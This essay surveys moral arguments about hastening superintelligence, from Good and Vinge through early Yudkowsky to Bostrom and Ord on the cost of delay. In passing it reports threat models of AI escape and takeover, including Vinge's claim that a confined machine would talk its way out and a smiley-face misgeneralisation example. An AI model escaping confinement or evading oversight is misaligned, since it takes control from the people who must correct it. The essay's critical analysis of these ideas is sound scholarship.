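# Moral arguments for and against hastening transformative technology

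## What is meant by hastening a transformative technology?

A transformative technology is one that would change human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The main example is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, though writers have also debated molecular nanotechnology and medicine that would halt ageing. Hastening such a technology means making it arrive earlier than it otherwise would, for instance by funding the research, supplying the computers or lifting legal restrictions. Since the 1990s some writers have argued that people ought to do this, because each year of delay brings deaths and hardship that the technology could have prevented. Others reply that making it safe comes first, and some argue that nobody should build it at all.

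### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

Much of the debate goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) argued that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to design a better machine, and an "explosion" will follow. He left open whether this would end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

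In a passage that later writers quote, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage often drop the proviso.

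Good's argument makes continued improvement plausible, but it doesn't establish how much each generation of machines would gain over the one before, which determines how far and how fast improvement would go. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50 per cent more capable, and each later gain is half the previous one. Improvement never stops, but capability never passes about 2.4 times its starting level. Now suppose that every generation gains 50 per cent and takes half as long to build as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many generations fit into two years, at which point the formula has no finite value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. No real process would follow the curve all the way, since machines need energy and materials, but one could follow it for long enough to matter.

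Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat interprets Good as thinking that problems such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race had become too hard for humans to solve unaided. But in a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

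The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the prospect its usual name, a "technological singularity", meaning the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by technology and the rapid change that people expect to follow. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, explains the speed of this change by comparison with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" trials in their heads. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would outpace humans in the same way. Vinge saw four routes to such minds: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human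 intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Some writers use "singularity" more loosely for accelerating change in general, as the mathematician John von Neumann apparently did in the 1950s, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part.

Vinge then asked whether people could avoid the singularity and, if not, whether they could guide it so as to survive. He allowed that it might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress might level off before the singularity occurred. But he argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings so great an economic and military advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

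Vinge was pessimistic about guiding the technology, though not entirely without hope. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and using only results that people had examined. Vinge thought a confined machine that reasoned a million times faster than its guards would eventually talk its way out. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. Still, he thought people would set the initial conditions, and that small differences in these could have large effects. He recommended more work on "intelligence amplification", meaning tools and interfaces that make people more capable. He had hoped to show that this approach was safer, but ended up sure only that it might give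 people more options. He worried that amplified people could form a sinister elite, and that they would keep an evolved tendency towards deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack.

Vinge's prediction of the singularity did not include advice to hurry, but by the later 1990s some enthusiasts had concluded that there was a duty to bring it about quickly. Reaching that conclusion from his prediction requires moral premises and some care about what exactly people are choosing.

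### Whether, when, in what order and how carefully

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish four choices: whether to build a technology at all, when to build it, in what order relative to other technologies, and how carefully. Someone can favour building superintelligence but oppose hurrying. Even if Vinge was right that somebody will build it, the date could still move by decades.

Delaying a technology forfeits much less than refusing it. If a technology would bring roughly equal benefits every year once it arrived, a ten-year delay would forfeit ten years of benefits, while refusing it permanently would forfeit all of them. The opportunity cost of delay is the good that people lose because a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to calculate this loss in 2003. A pause, meaning a deliberate halt in developing or deploying a technology,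 is a delay if it has an end and a refusal if it doesn't. An argument that people should never forgo superintelligence is therefore a weak objection to pausing work on it for five years.

The order in which technologies arrive can change even if the date of a particular technology does not. A country that expects cheap genetic engineering in 2040 could spend the years before then developing vaccines and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and so be far better protected when the technology arrives that year. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. General acceleration, by contrast, would bring both vaccines and engineered viruses sooner. Vinge's plea for intelligence amplification is partly a proposal about order, since it would advance one route to superhuman intelligence alongside another.

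Care is the easiest of the four to confuse with timing, because it usually takes time. But it also takes money, skilled people and a willingness to discard a bad design, and a developer can add those without changing the date. A single proposal often involves several of the choices. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety measures could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He was proposing both a later date and a different order, since safety work would continue while capabilities work slowed. His proposal leaves open whether superintelligence should ever arrive.

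### Permitted, good or required

The moral claims about hastening also differ in strength. The weakest is that hastening is permitted, so a researcher who speeds up AI does nothing wrong. Another is that hastening is good, meaning it would make the world better. The strongest is that hastening is a duty, so people who could do it and decline act wrongly.

Any act that is a duty is also permitted, but not every permitted act is good, and some acts with good results are not permitted. Playing the piano badly at home is permitted and makes the world no better. Killing one healthy person and using the organs to save five others might leave more people alive, but almost everyone thinks it is forbidden. For the same reason, evidence that hastening AI would raise average welfare does not by itself entitle a company to impose the danger on people who never agreed to it. A good act also need not be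 a duty. Giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable, but few would blame someone for not doing it.

Anyone who claims there is a duty also has to specify who has it. If governments ought to fund faster research, it doesn't follow that a given student ought to drop medicine and take up computer science.

Most careful defenders of a duty to hasten a technology mean that we should hasten it, other things being equal. The British philosopher W. D. Ross called duties of this kind prima facie duties. Someone who has promised to meet a friend has a duty to turn up, but is right to stop on the way to help at the scene of an accident. The promise still has some force, which is why the friend is owed an explanation. In the same way, there may be a real duty to bring a life-saving technology sooner whenever doing so sacrifices nothing else that matters. A proven cancer drug stuck in a warehouse is a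 clear case. But we can infer little from the drug case about superintelligence, where the dispute is over whether speed also raises the danger, and so whether other things are equal.

### Expected value and two kinds of risk

Many of the arguments weigh speed against danger by expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose a disease kills 500 people a year and a new treatment would end it. If doctors release the treatment untested, there is a 1 per cent chance that it will kill 20,000 people, which comes to 200 expected deaths (0.01 × 20,000). A year of tests would remove the danger, but 500 people would die of the disease in the meantime. Releasing the treatment at once therefore has the lower expected toll. If the chance of disaster were 4 per cent, the expected toll would be 800 and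 waiting would be better. The expected tolls are equal when the chance is 2.5 per cent (500 ÷ 20,000).

So far the example has assumed that the tests work perfectly. If a year of testing only reduced the danger from 4 per cent to 3, waiting would lead to 500 deaths from the disease and 600 expected deaths from the treatment, a total of 1,100, compared with 800 for immediate release. Here a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it reduces the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. If nothing could bring the danger below 4 per cent and the treatment were never released, the disease would kill more people within two years than the 800 expected to die from the treatment.

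This method treats a 1 per cent chance of 20,000 deaths as being as bad as 200 certain deaths. Not everyone accepts that, especially when the people at risk have had no say.

The 500 deaths a year in the example come from a background risk, the ongoing risk of death or catastrophe while the new technology is absent, sometimes called state risk. The chance that the treatment itself goes wrong is a transition risk, which people run once, when they introduce the technology. Background risk accumulates over time, so a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 9.5 per cent over a century. Hastening the technology shortens people's exposure to background risk but may raise the transition risk by leaving less time to prepare.

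The outcome feared from superintelligence is an existential catastrophe, which would be worse than any number of deaths in the example. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. Survivors of other disasters can rebuild and do better next time, but an existential catastrophe leaves either no survivors or survivors who can no longer achieve what people once could have.

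How bad extinction would be depends on whose welfare counts. An impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on present choices. Extinction is then far worse than the deaths it involves, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. A person-affecting view counts only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone does. On this view, nobody is wronged or harmed by never being born, so the deaths of living people from illness and old age make up a much larger share of the total harm. An eighty-year-old waiting for a cure for ageing may then have a strong complaint against a twenty-year delay, even if the delay makes the distant future safer.

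### The pace of AI research in late 2026

Companies now partly decide when superintelligence will arrive, which for most of this history was a matter for speculation. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Benchmark scores of the company's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. It also warned that the speed-up might be confined to well-specified tasks, KSL noted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast the AI Futures Project published five days later, draws heavily on METR's figures. Barring a substantial deliberate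 slowdown, Lifland and colleagues expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this somewhat below half. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, and an international agreement to follow.

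## Why did early advocates of the singularity see speed as a duty?

In the 1990s nobody was close to building a superintelligence, and the people who first argued for hurrying were mostly enthusiasts on e-mail lists. The most explicit was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a seventeen-year-old American, who later reversed his position. On 18 November 1996, he announced a web essay about the incomprehensibility of beings smarter than humans in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). The essay gave readers an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

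*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the essay's opening lines. Yudkowsky reasoned that computing speed doubles every two years, so once AIs as able as people do the research, it should double every two years of *their* time, and each doubling should take half as much calendar time as the one before. He predicted the singularity for 2021 and said he would like to bring it about sooner. These lines may have been written after 1996, since the earliest version that a commenter on LessWrong's *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find dated from 2000.

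Yudkowsky gave his moral reason for hurrying two weeks after the announcement, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky 1996). Most goals, he wrote, serve further goals. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. The chain usually ends in a goal that comes from evolution or upbringing and has no further justification. He thought the real meaning of life would be a goal that justified itself and held for every mind. He couldn't work out what it was, so for the time being he adopted the goal "Find the Meaning via Singularity".

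### The argument of 1997

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky 2008), he reconstructed the argument as he had held it in about 1997. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Either some outcomes are objectively better than others, so that life has a meaning, or none are.
2. If none are, every outcome has a value of zero. That case adds nothing to the expected value of any action, so people can ignore it when they decide what to do.
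3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Philosophers have argued about the answer for some 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans.
5. A superintelligence could solve it.
6. Having solved it, the superintelligence would act on the answer.
7. So creating a superintelligence is the right thing to do.

Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory, which he warned was unreliable, and he refused to reread his old work. But the texts of the time support much of it. The December 1996 post contains both the self-justifying goal and the claim that superintelligences, which he called "Powers", would be ethical. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a moderate probability to life being meaningless and said that this possibility "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations".

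To the objection that a superintelligence might exterminate humanity, Yudkowsky replied that either extermination would be the right thing to do, in which case nobody should object, or there is no right thing to do, in which case the objection has no force. Evidence of danger could therefore do almost nothing to weaken his argument. By September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky 1998), he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for "spare atoms". Even so, he wrote that the probabilities of such outcomes could vary between 0 and 90 per cent without much affecting his commitment.

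### If nothing matters

The arithmetic about meaninglessness is correct, though limited. Let *p* be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let V(A) be the value of action A if they are. If they aren't, A has value 0, so its expected value is *p* × V(A) + (1 − *p*) × 0. As long as *p* isn't zero, one action has a higher expected value than another exactly when its V is higher.

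In 2008 Yudkowsky criticized his earlier idea of utility as a kind of substance that a meaningless life would lack. Utilities only express how outcomes compare. If every outcome of a meaningless life had a utility of 100 instead of zero, the possibility that life is meaningless would still have no effect on which action is best, because all its outcomes would be equal.

But it is far from clear that all outcomes are equally good if there is no objective morality. A mother who becomes convinced that no moral law applies to every possible mind will still want her child to live. The argument leaves out the possibility that good and bad depend on human concerns, which another mind could fully understand without sharing. In that case, extermination would be a catastrophe whatever the superintelligence thought of it.

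As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that nothing matters, a 10 per cent chance that an objective morality exists and a superintelligence would follow it, and a 50 per cent chance that what matters depends on human concerns that a hastily built superintelligence would not share. Suppose also that building one in haste is worth +100 in the second case and −100 in the third. The first case contributes zero, as Yudkowsky claimed, but the expected value is 10 − 50, or −40, so the argument for building still fails.

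Yudkowsky himself came close to admitting that, even without an objective morality, not all outcomes would be equally good. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, a manifesto he revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that if there was no objective morality, he would choose "Apotheosis", by which he meant endless growth for every human being.

In 1998, Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, challenged the claim that the meaning of life is too hard for humans. He was writing on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of strongly individualist technological optimists. Yudkowsky's argument assumed that nobody knows what the objective morality is. Bostrom replied that people may be ignorant of much of morality and still know some of it, for example that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. Yudkowsky would say only that there was at least a 90 per cent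 probability that such torture was not right, though he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He agreed that his argument would fail if its premise was wrong.

His answer also supports taking precautions, though he seems not to have noticed. If 90 per cent confidence is enough to justify shooting someone, then similar confidence that killing everyone is wrong is enough to justify precautions against a machine that might do so, even without a finished moral theory.

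### Would a superintelligence do what is right?

The case for speed depends mostly on the assumption that a superintelligence would act on whatever moral truth it found. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't thought to state this assumption in full. He had taken "should" to mean something that compels any mind that understands it, and had assumed that people meant the same thing by "right".

Yudkowsky gave his fullest defence in *Singularity Analysis*. An AI that improves itself will rebuild its mind many times, and each rebuilding tests its goals. He argued that a goal with no justification could fade at any stage and would not return, whereas a rational goal would draw support from everything else the AI believed. He gave an 85 per cent chance that rational goals were certain to win beyond some level of intelligence. Even if they could lose, he thought it nearly certain that they wouldn't.

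This assumes that some final goals are rational in the sense that an AI could reach them by reasoning alone. If no final goal has a deeper justification, reasoning can't favor one over another. An AI also has a reason to protect whatever goal it starts with. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that a successor with different goals would make fewer.

In about 1997, Yudkowsky replied to the old objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from facts alone. He argued that the same kind of reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every cause comes from an earlier cause. He grouped morality, existence and consciousness as problems that probably lay outside human concepts, and took this as another reason to build a mind that could solve them. In 2008 he thought he had been trying to reason from his own confusion. Not knowing how an "ought" could arise gave him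 no grounds for trusting that a machine would find one and obey it.

Bostrom's simpler objection, in 1998, was that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He was prepared to believe that a sufficiently intelligent being would *recognise* good and bad, but he saw whether it would care as a separate matter. He therefore wanted designers to give superintelligences strong moral drives, preferably including a high value on human survival.

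Yudkowsky called building kindness to humans into an AI exactly the wrong answer, because designers couldn't foresee what such values would lead to. An AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to change in any way, even to relieve their boredom, and he would have preferred a quick death. If an AI would otherwise exterminate people, he gave built-in constraints a 1 per cent chance of getting them into paradise instead. He thought designers should make the AI seek correct answers, whatever these turned out to be, and that it would be immoral to make sure it was kind to humans.

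The fear of badly stated values is reasonable, but leaving the values out doesn't remove the danger. A machine that seeks correct moral answers needs some test of correctness, and its designers can get that test wrong too. If a small mistake at the start could lead to something worse than death, that is a strong reason to take more time.

The philosopher Steve Petersen later offered a better defence of the idea, one that doesn't require a moral truth that compels every mind. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) starts from a machine whose makers want it to produce as many paperclips as possible. They couldn't specify even this goal completely. They would have to say, for example, whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if the machine has used up all the paper it could have held. A machine with a goal of any complexity must therefore learn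 the details. But learning needs a standard of correctness, and if the standard is a further goal, then that further goal was the real final goal all along. Petersen instead makes coherence the standard, so the machine looks for the version of its goal that fits best with its other goals and with its beliefs about the world.

He argues that an agent's coherence has to hold over time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows that she will care when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent cooperates with its later selves. Because software can copy and rewrite itself, a machine has no sharp line between a later self and a descendant, and it will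 see its descendants as pursuing the same goal.

Petersen then applies this backwards. The machine's designers are its predecessors, so it should interpret its goal in light of theirs, which means making *useful* paperclips. The designers' goals in turn grew out of other people's, so the machine ends up looking for whatever best reconciles everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this search plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

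The hardest part of Petersen's argument to accept is the backwards step, in which the machine treats its examples as evidence of what its designers wanted. It isn't obvious that coherence requires this. A son may know exactly why his parents wanted him to join the family firm and still coherently want to be a musician. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky, who by then thought that intelligence alone guaranteed nothing, described a machine whose designers show it happy, smiling people as examples of what is valuable. While it is weak, it makes people smile, and everything seems to be going well. Once it is smart enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, it covers the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. This machine did learn its goal from the examples, but it learned to value smiles rather than what its designers wanted.

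Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to state in full, such as making as many objects as possible of an exact alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, whereas the 1997 argument required a probability much closer to certainty. He thinks 30 per cent is high enough to affect how much money people should spend on AI safety, given what else the money could buy, but he still advises great caution.

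### Why it had to be soon

Even if every step of that argument were sound, it would show only that someone should build a superintelligence eventually. In the exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky said he didn't morally care when the singularity happened, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so. The universe had already gone fifteen billion years without one, so he thought a better chance of success was worth far more than an earlier date. His case for hurrying depended on his belief that the longer the singularity took, the more likely humanity was to destroy itself first.

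Bostrom argued that if postponing the singularity by a year would greatly increase the chance that everyone now alive survived it, people should wait. A year or two might let designers adjust the machine's goals to make it more likely to be moral. He granted that sooner might be a good rule of thumb, and that the danger of humanity wiping itself out was a valid consideration. But he denied that sooner was *always* better, and he wanted as many precautions as time allowed. He also suggested that people first improve their ability to decide what to do, through education, research and better ways of pooling information.

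Yudkowsky replied that circumstances could affect how much harm a delay did, but not whether it did harm. He compared waiting to choosing stupidity over intelligence with the world at stake. He argued that if it was right for living people to survive, the superintelligence would see this and act on it. If it turned out not to follow morality at all, that would be a serious problem, but he saw no way to find out without trying.

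By Yudkowsky's own standard, though, Bostrom's year of delay would be worth taking if, say, the background risk was 1 per cent a year and the extra work cut the transition risk from 20 per cent to 18. He could rule this out in advance only by assuming that nothing people did in that year would make the machine safer. He could assume this because he expected the machine to find the right answer without their help. So the claim that delay is always harmful depends on the same doubtful premise as the claim that a superintelligence would be ethical.

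Yudkowsky told Bostrom that for any being short of a superintelligence the end does not justify the means, and that he would not grossly violate ordinary morality to reach the singularity. But in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI research and, if that failed, to evade it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky planned to write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He expected AI in about 2020 at the current rate of progress, but he wanted it to arrive before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. Given that deadline, he wrote that people couldn't risk being "picky, at all" about what kind of singularity they got. He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep the project going for three years. The Singularity Institute, a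 nonprofit to do such work, was founded in July 2000.

### What *The Singularitarian Principles* kept

*The Singularitarian Principles* is milder in form than the slogan of 1996. Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that the singularity is desirable and works towards it. One of the four principles that make up the definition requires Singularitarians to share whatever fate they expect for the rest of humanity, which excludes anyone who wants a private singularity. None of the four mentions speed. The case for speed comes under a further principle, "Solidarity", which a Singularitarian could reject.

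He still believed that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible. He argued that someone would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that an intelligence could at least have a conscience. Leaving this to a later generation wouldn't change the options, he thought, and many people alive at the time would die of old age in the meantime. About 150,000 people were dying every day, and he wanted his four grandparents, all still alive, to live to see the singularity. He added that the coercion needed for a long delay would drive the work into secrecy, probably in the hands of rogue states or terrorists. He even thought that a singularity certain to kill everyone might be a goal humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

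People would die of old age during a delay, and those deaths count against it whether or not there is an objective morality. The point about secrecy is a reason to oppose bans that governments impose by force, but it hardly applies to a developer who chooses to spend another year on testing. A later generation might face the same two options, but it could be much better prepared for them, as Bostrom had argued.

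Yudkowsky had become less confident that intelligence brings goodness. He now called it "probably true" that a superintelligent being would also be super-ethical, and "unknown" whether its ethics would include anything that humans would recognise as kindness. He had also begun to work on what he called Friendly AI, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) he tried to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent. If benevolence depends on design, time spent on the design can reduce the danger, and delay is no longer harmful by definition. But he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008) that he didn't call for a halt in 2001.

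In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that urgency had lowered his standards. He had been good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but had never examined his own as severely. With so many lives at stake, he had felt obliged to go ahead at full speed with the best concepts he had. In 2008 he answered that a vague idea may be useful while someone is still looking for a better one, but "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding." The machine has to meet the standard needed for success, however good the reasons for hurrying.

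That is a persuasive criticism of trusting a best guess, but it assumes that builders know whether they have met the standard. If each year of work improves the odds only somewhat, the loss from another year of preparation will eventually outweigh the gain. How soon this happens depends on how much is lost in a year of waiting.

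## What does delay cost if future generations count?

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that loss. He began with the impersonal view and asked what an advanced civilisation could do with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. As long as nobody uses that energy, people who could have had good lives never exist.

### The loss per second

Bostrom confined the estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that future people could be simulated minds running on computers, and took three rough figures from earlier work: 10¹³ stars in the supercluster (a one followed by thirteen zeros), 10⁴² computer operations per second from the energy of each star, and at most 10¹⁷ operations per second to match a human brain. The sum then goes as follows:

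1. All the stars together could power 10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵ operations per second.
2. That is enough for 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.
3. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.
4. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

Anyone who doubts that a simulated mind would be a person can use Bostrom's lower estimate, which counts only biological humans. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives, over a thousand times the Earth's present population. Bostrom also mentioned a far higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but he didn't rely on it because it depends on people using all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

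Utilitarians think people should produce as much total welfare as they can, so given these numbers, it seems they should all favor the greatest possible speed. Bringing the settlement of the supercluster forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, which is more good than any charity for living people could do. Bostrom thought the same conclusion held for people with a richer idea of a good life, one that includes friendship, character or the appreciation of beauty.

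### Why Bostrom put safety first

A delay costs a small slice of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe costs nearly all of it. Suppose the usable future lasts *T* years, each year of it is worth *w*, and the probability that civilisation gets that far is *p*. The expected value is then *p* × *w* × *T*. Now suppose people wait *d* years and use the time to raise the probability by Δ. Waiting is better if

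(*p* + Δ) × *w* × (*T* − *d*) > *p* × *w* × *T*.

For a short delay, this means Δ must exceed roughly *p* × *d*/*T*. Since *p* is at most 1, any gain above *d*/*T* is enough.

Bostrom pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically hasten or delay technology by years or decades. If *T* is a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, and a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one part in a hundred million.

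The value of a year, *w*, appears on both sides and cancels, so the comparison is the same whether a second is worth 10²⁹ lives or 10¹³. On the higher estimate, a ten-year delay loses 10³⁷ lives, but one percentage point of risk loses 10⁴³, a million times as many. Writers now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the larger loss, that of never settling the stars at all, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out.

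Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could simplify their principle to "Minimize existential risk!" This principle favors delay only if the delay reduces that risk. A delay that leaves the risk unchanged is a pure loss, and one that adds to it, say by exposing people to ten more years of background risk, is much worse. On the impersonal view, then, the date matters almost entirely through its effect on risk, but the argument leaves open whether haste makes the world safer or more dangerous. It also assumes that people can change the risk. If they couldn't, speed would be the only thing left to improve.

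### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

The billion years in this calculation is a round number, but we can check it against cosmology. The universe is expanding ever faster, so galaxies that a spacecraft could reach if it left today will be out of reach later. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how quickly this happens. He finds that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy currently within 16.5 billion light years, a region that contains about 20 billion galaxies. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does. Redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light.

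The radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light year per year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies. Ord puts the loss at 0.02 per cent after a million years, 2 per cent after a hundred million and 20 per cent after a billion. A spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but the percentages would stay nearly the same.

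By this measure, a ten-year delay loses one part in 500 million, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of around 50 million years. Ord accepts that the loss of whole galaxies is beyond ordinary comprehension, but he thinks the proportion is what matters for most purposes. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of spacecraft, the chance of success or the quality of the eventual civilisation by one part in 5 billion. Ord had already rejected a "grand strategy of haste" for this reason in *The Precipice* (2020). His figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, though he notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model.

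The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar answer in 2013 with a cruder estimate, described in the Forum's entry. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so its resources probably lose no more than about one part in 10 billion of their value each year. By waiting a decade, people would then lose about a billionth of what they could achieve. If the decade carries a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk is a thousandth, which is a million times more.

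### Discounting and lives worth living

Bostrom's comparison gives a year of happy life the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists usually discount later benefits, and Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, explains why he does not. Money received later is worth less because people could have invested it in the meantime, and because later recipients will probably be richer. Neither reason applies to welfare itself, so the only remaining reason to discount it is a preference for having good things sooner. People may have that preference about their own lives, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when somebody else receives a benefit.

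Bostrom wrote that the waste from delay would still be enormous with some discounting, but his case for putting safety first is much more sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay reduces the value of everything that follows by about 9.5 per cent, however long the future lasts. A civilisation with an 80 per cent chance of success would have to raise that chance above 88 per cent to make up for the delay. So anyone who discounts welfare at the rates economists commonly use can't use Bostrom's threshold of one part in a hundred million.

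He also assumed that future lives would be worth living. He considered this an undemanding assumption, because most people think present lives are usually worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least tolerable conditions. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) challenges this assumption. The paper finds that some global health charities do more good per dollar than work on existential risk if people are ignorant enough about whether the long-term future would be good on balance. This doubt equally weakens the cases for protecting the future and for hurrying towards it.

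### Does the end date move too?

Even with all these assumptions, advancing progress may not add any value. Ord draws humanity's future as a curve of the value people produce at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value. If all progress happened a year earlier, the curve would shift a year to the left. The effect on the area depends on whether the end of the curve also moves.

Suppose civilisation has five centuries left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, or 15 in all, and a burst of progress puts it a century ahead. If an asteroid will end civilisation on the same date regardless, the five centuries will now be worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, or 20 in all, because a century at level 6 has in effect replaced one at level 1. But suppose the end comes from a weapon that people will invent once they know enough physics. Then the end also comes a century earlier, leaving centuries worth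 2, 3, 4 and 5. The total falls to 14 because the century at level 1 is skipped and nothing is added at the end.

If people produce value at a rate of *v*₀ a year now and will produce it at a rate of *v*₁ a year when humanity ends, advancing progress by *t* years adds about (*v*₁ − *v*₀) × *t*, provided the end date is fixed. If the end also comes *t* years sooner, the change is −*v*₀ × *t*, which is a loss as long as life at present is good on balance.

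Ord set out the problem for a wider audience in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). His examples of fixed endings are the death of the sun, an asteroid and a supervolcano. Endings that progress could bring forward include nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources and a slow decline into bureaucracy or decadence. Ord doesn't try to say which kind is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He argues that historians have shown in detail how progress improved people's lives, but that none of this evidence bears on whether it also shortens humanity's future.

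Bostrom's estimate of the loss from each second of delay assumes a fixed end date. As Ord notes, Bostrom was considering an advance that would start the settlement of space earlier without changing when the stars burn out. But if every civilisation destroyed itself ten thousand years after building superintelligence, building it ten years later would also postpone the end by ten years. People would lose none of the time after superintelligence and would gain ten more years of life as it is now.

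A defender of speed could reply that progress brings forward protection against natural disasters. But Ord observes that the natural risk of extinction is small and that progress seems to be creating larger risks. A better reply, which he allows for, is that a civilisation that skips a year may also skip that year's danger. This could make the advance worthwhile even if all the later dangers arrived sooner. A defender could also propose advancing only the kinds of progress that make people safer, but this is differential technological development, which suggests that some other kinds of progress should wait.

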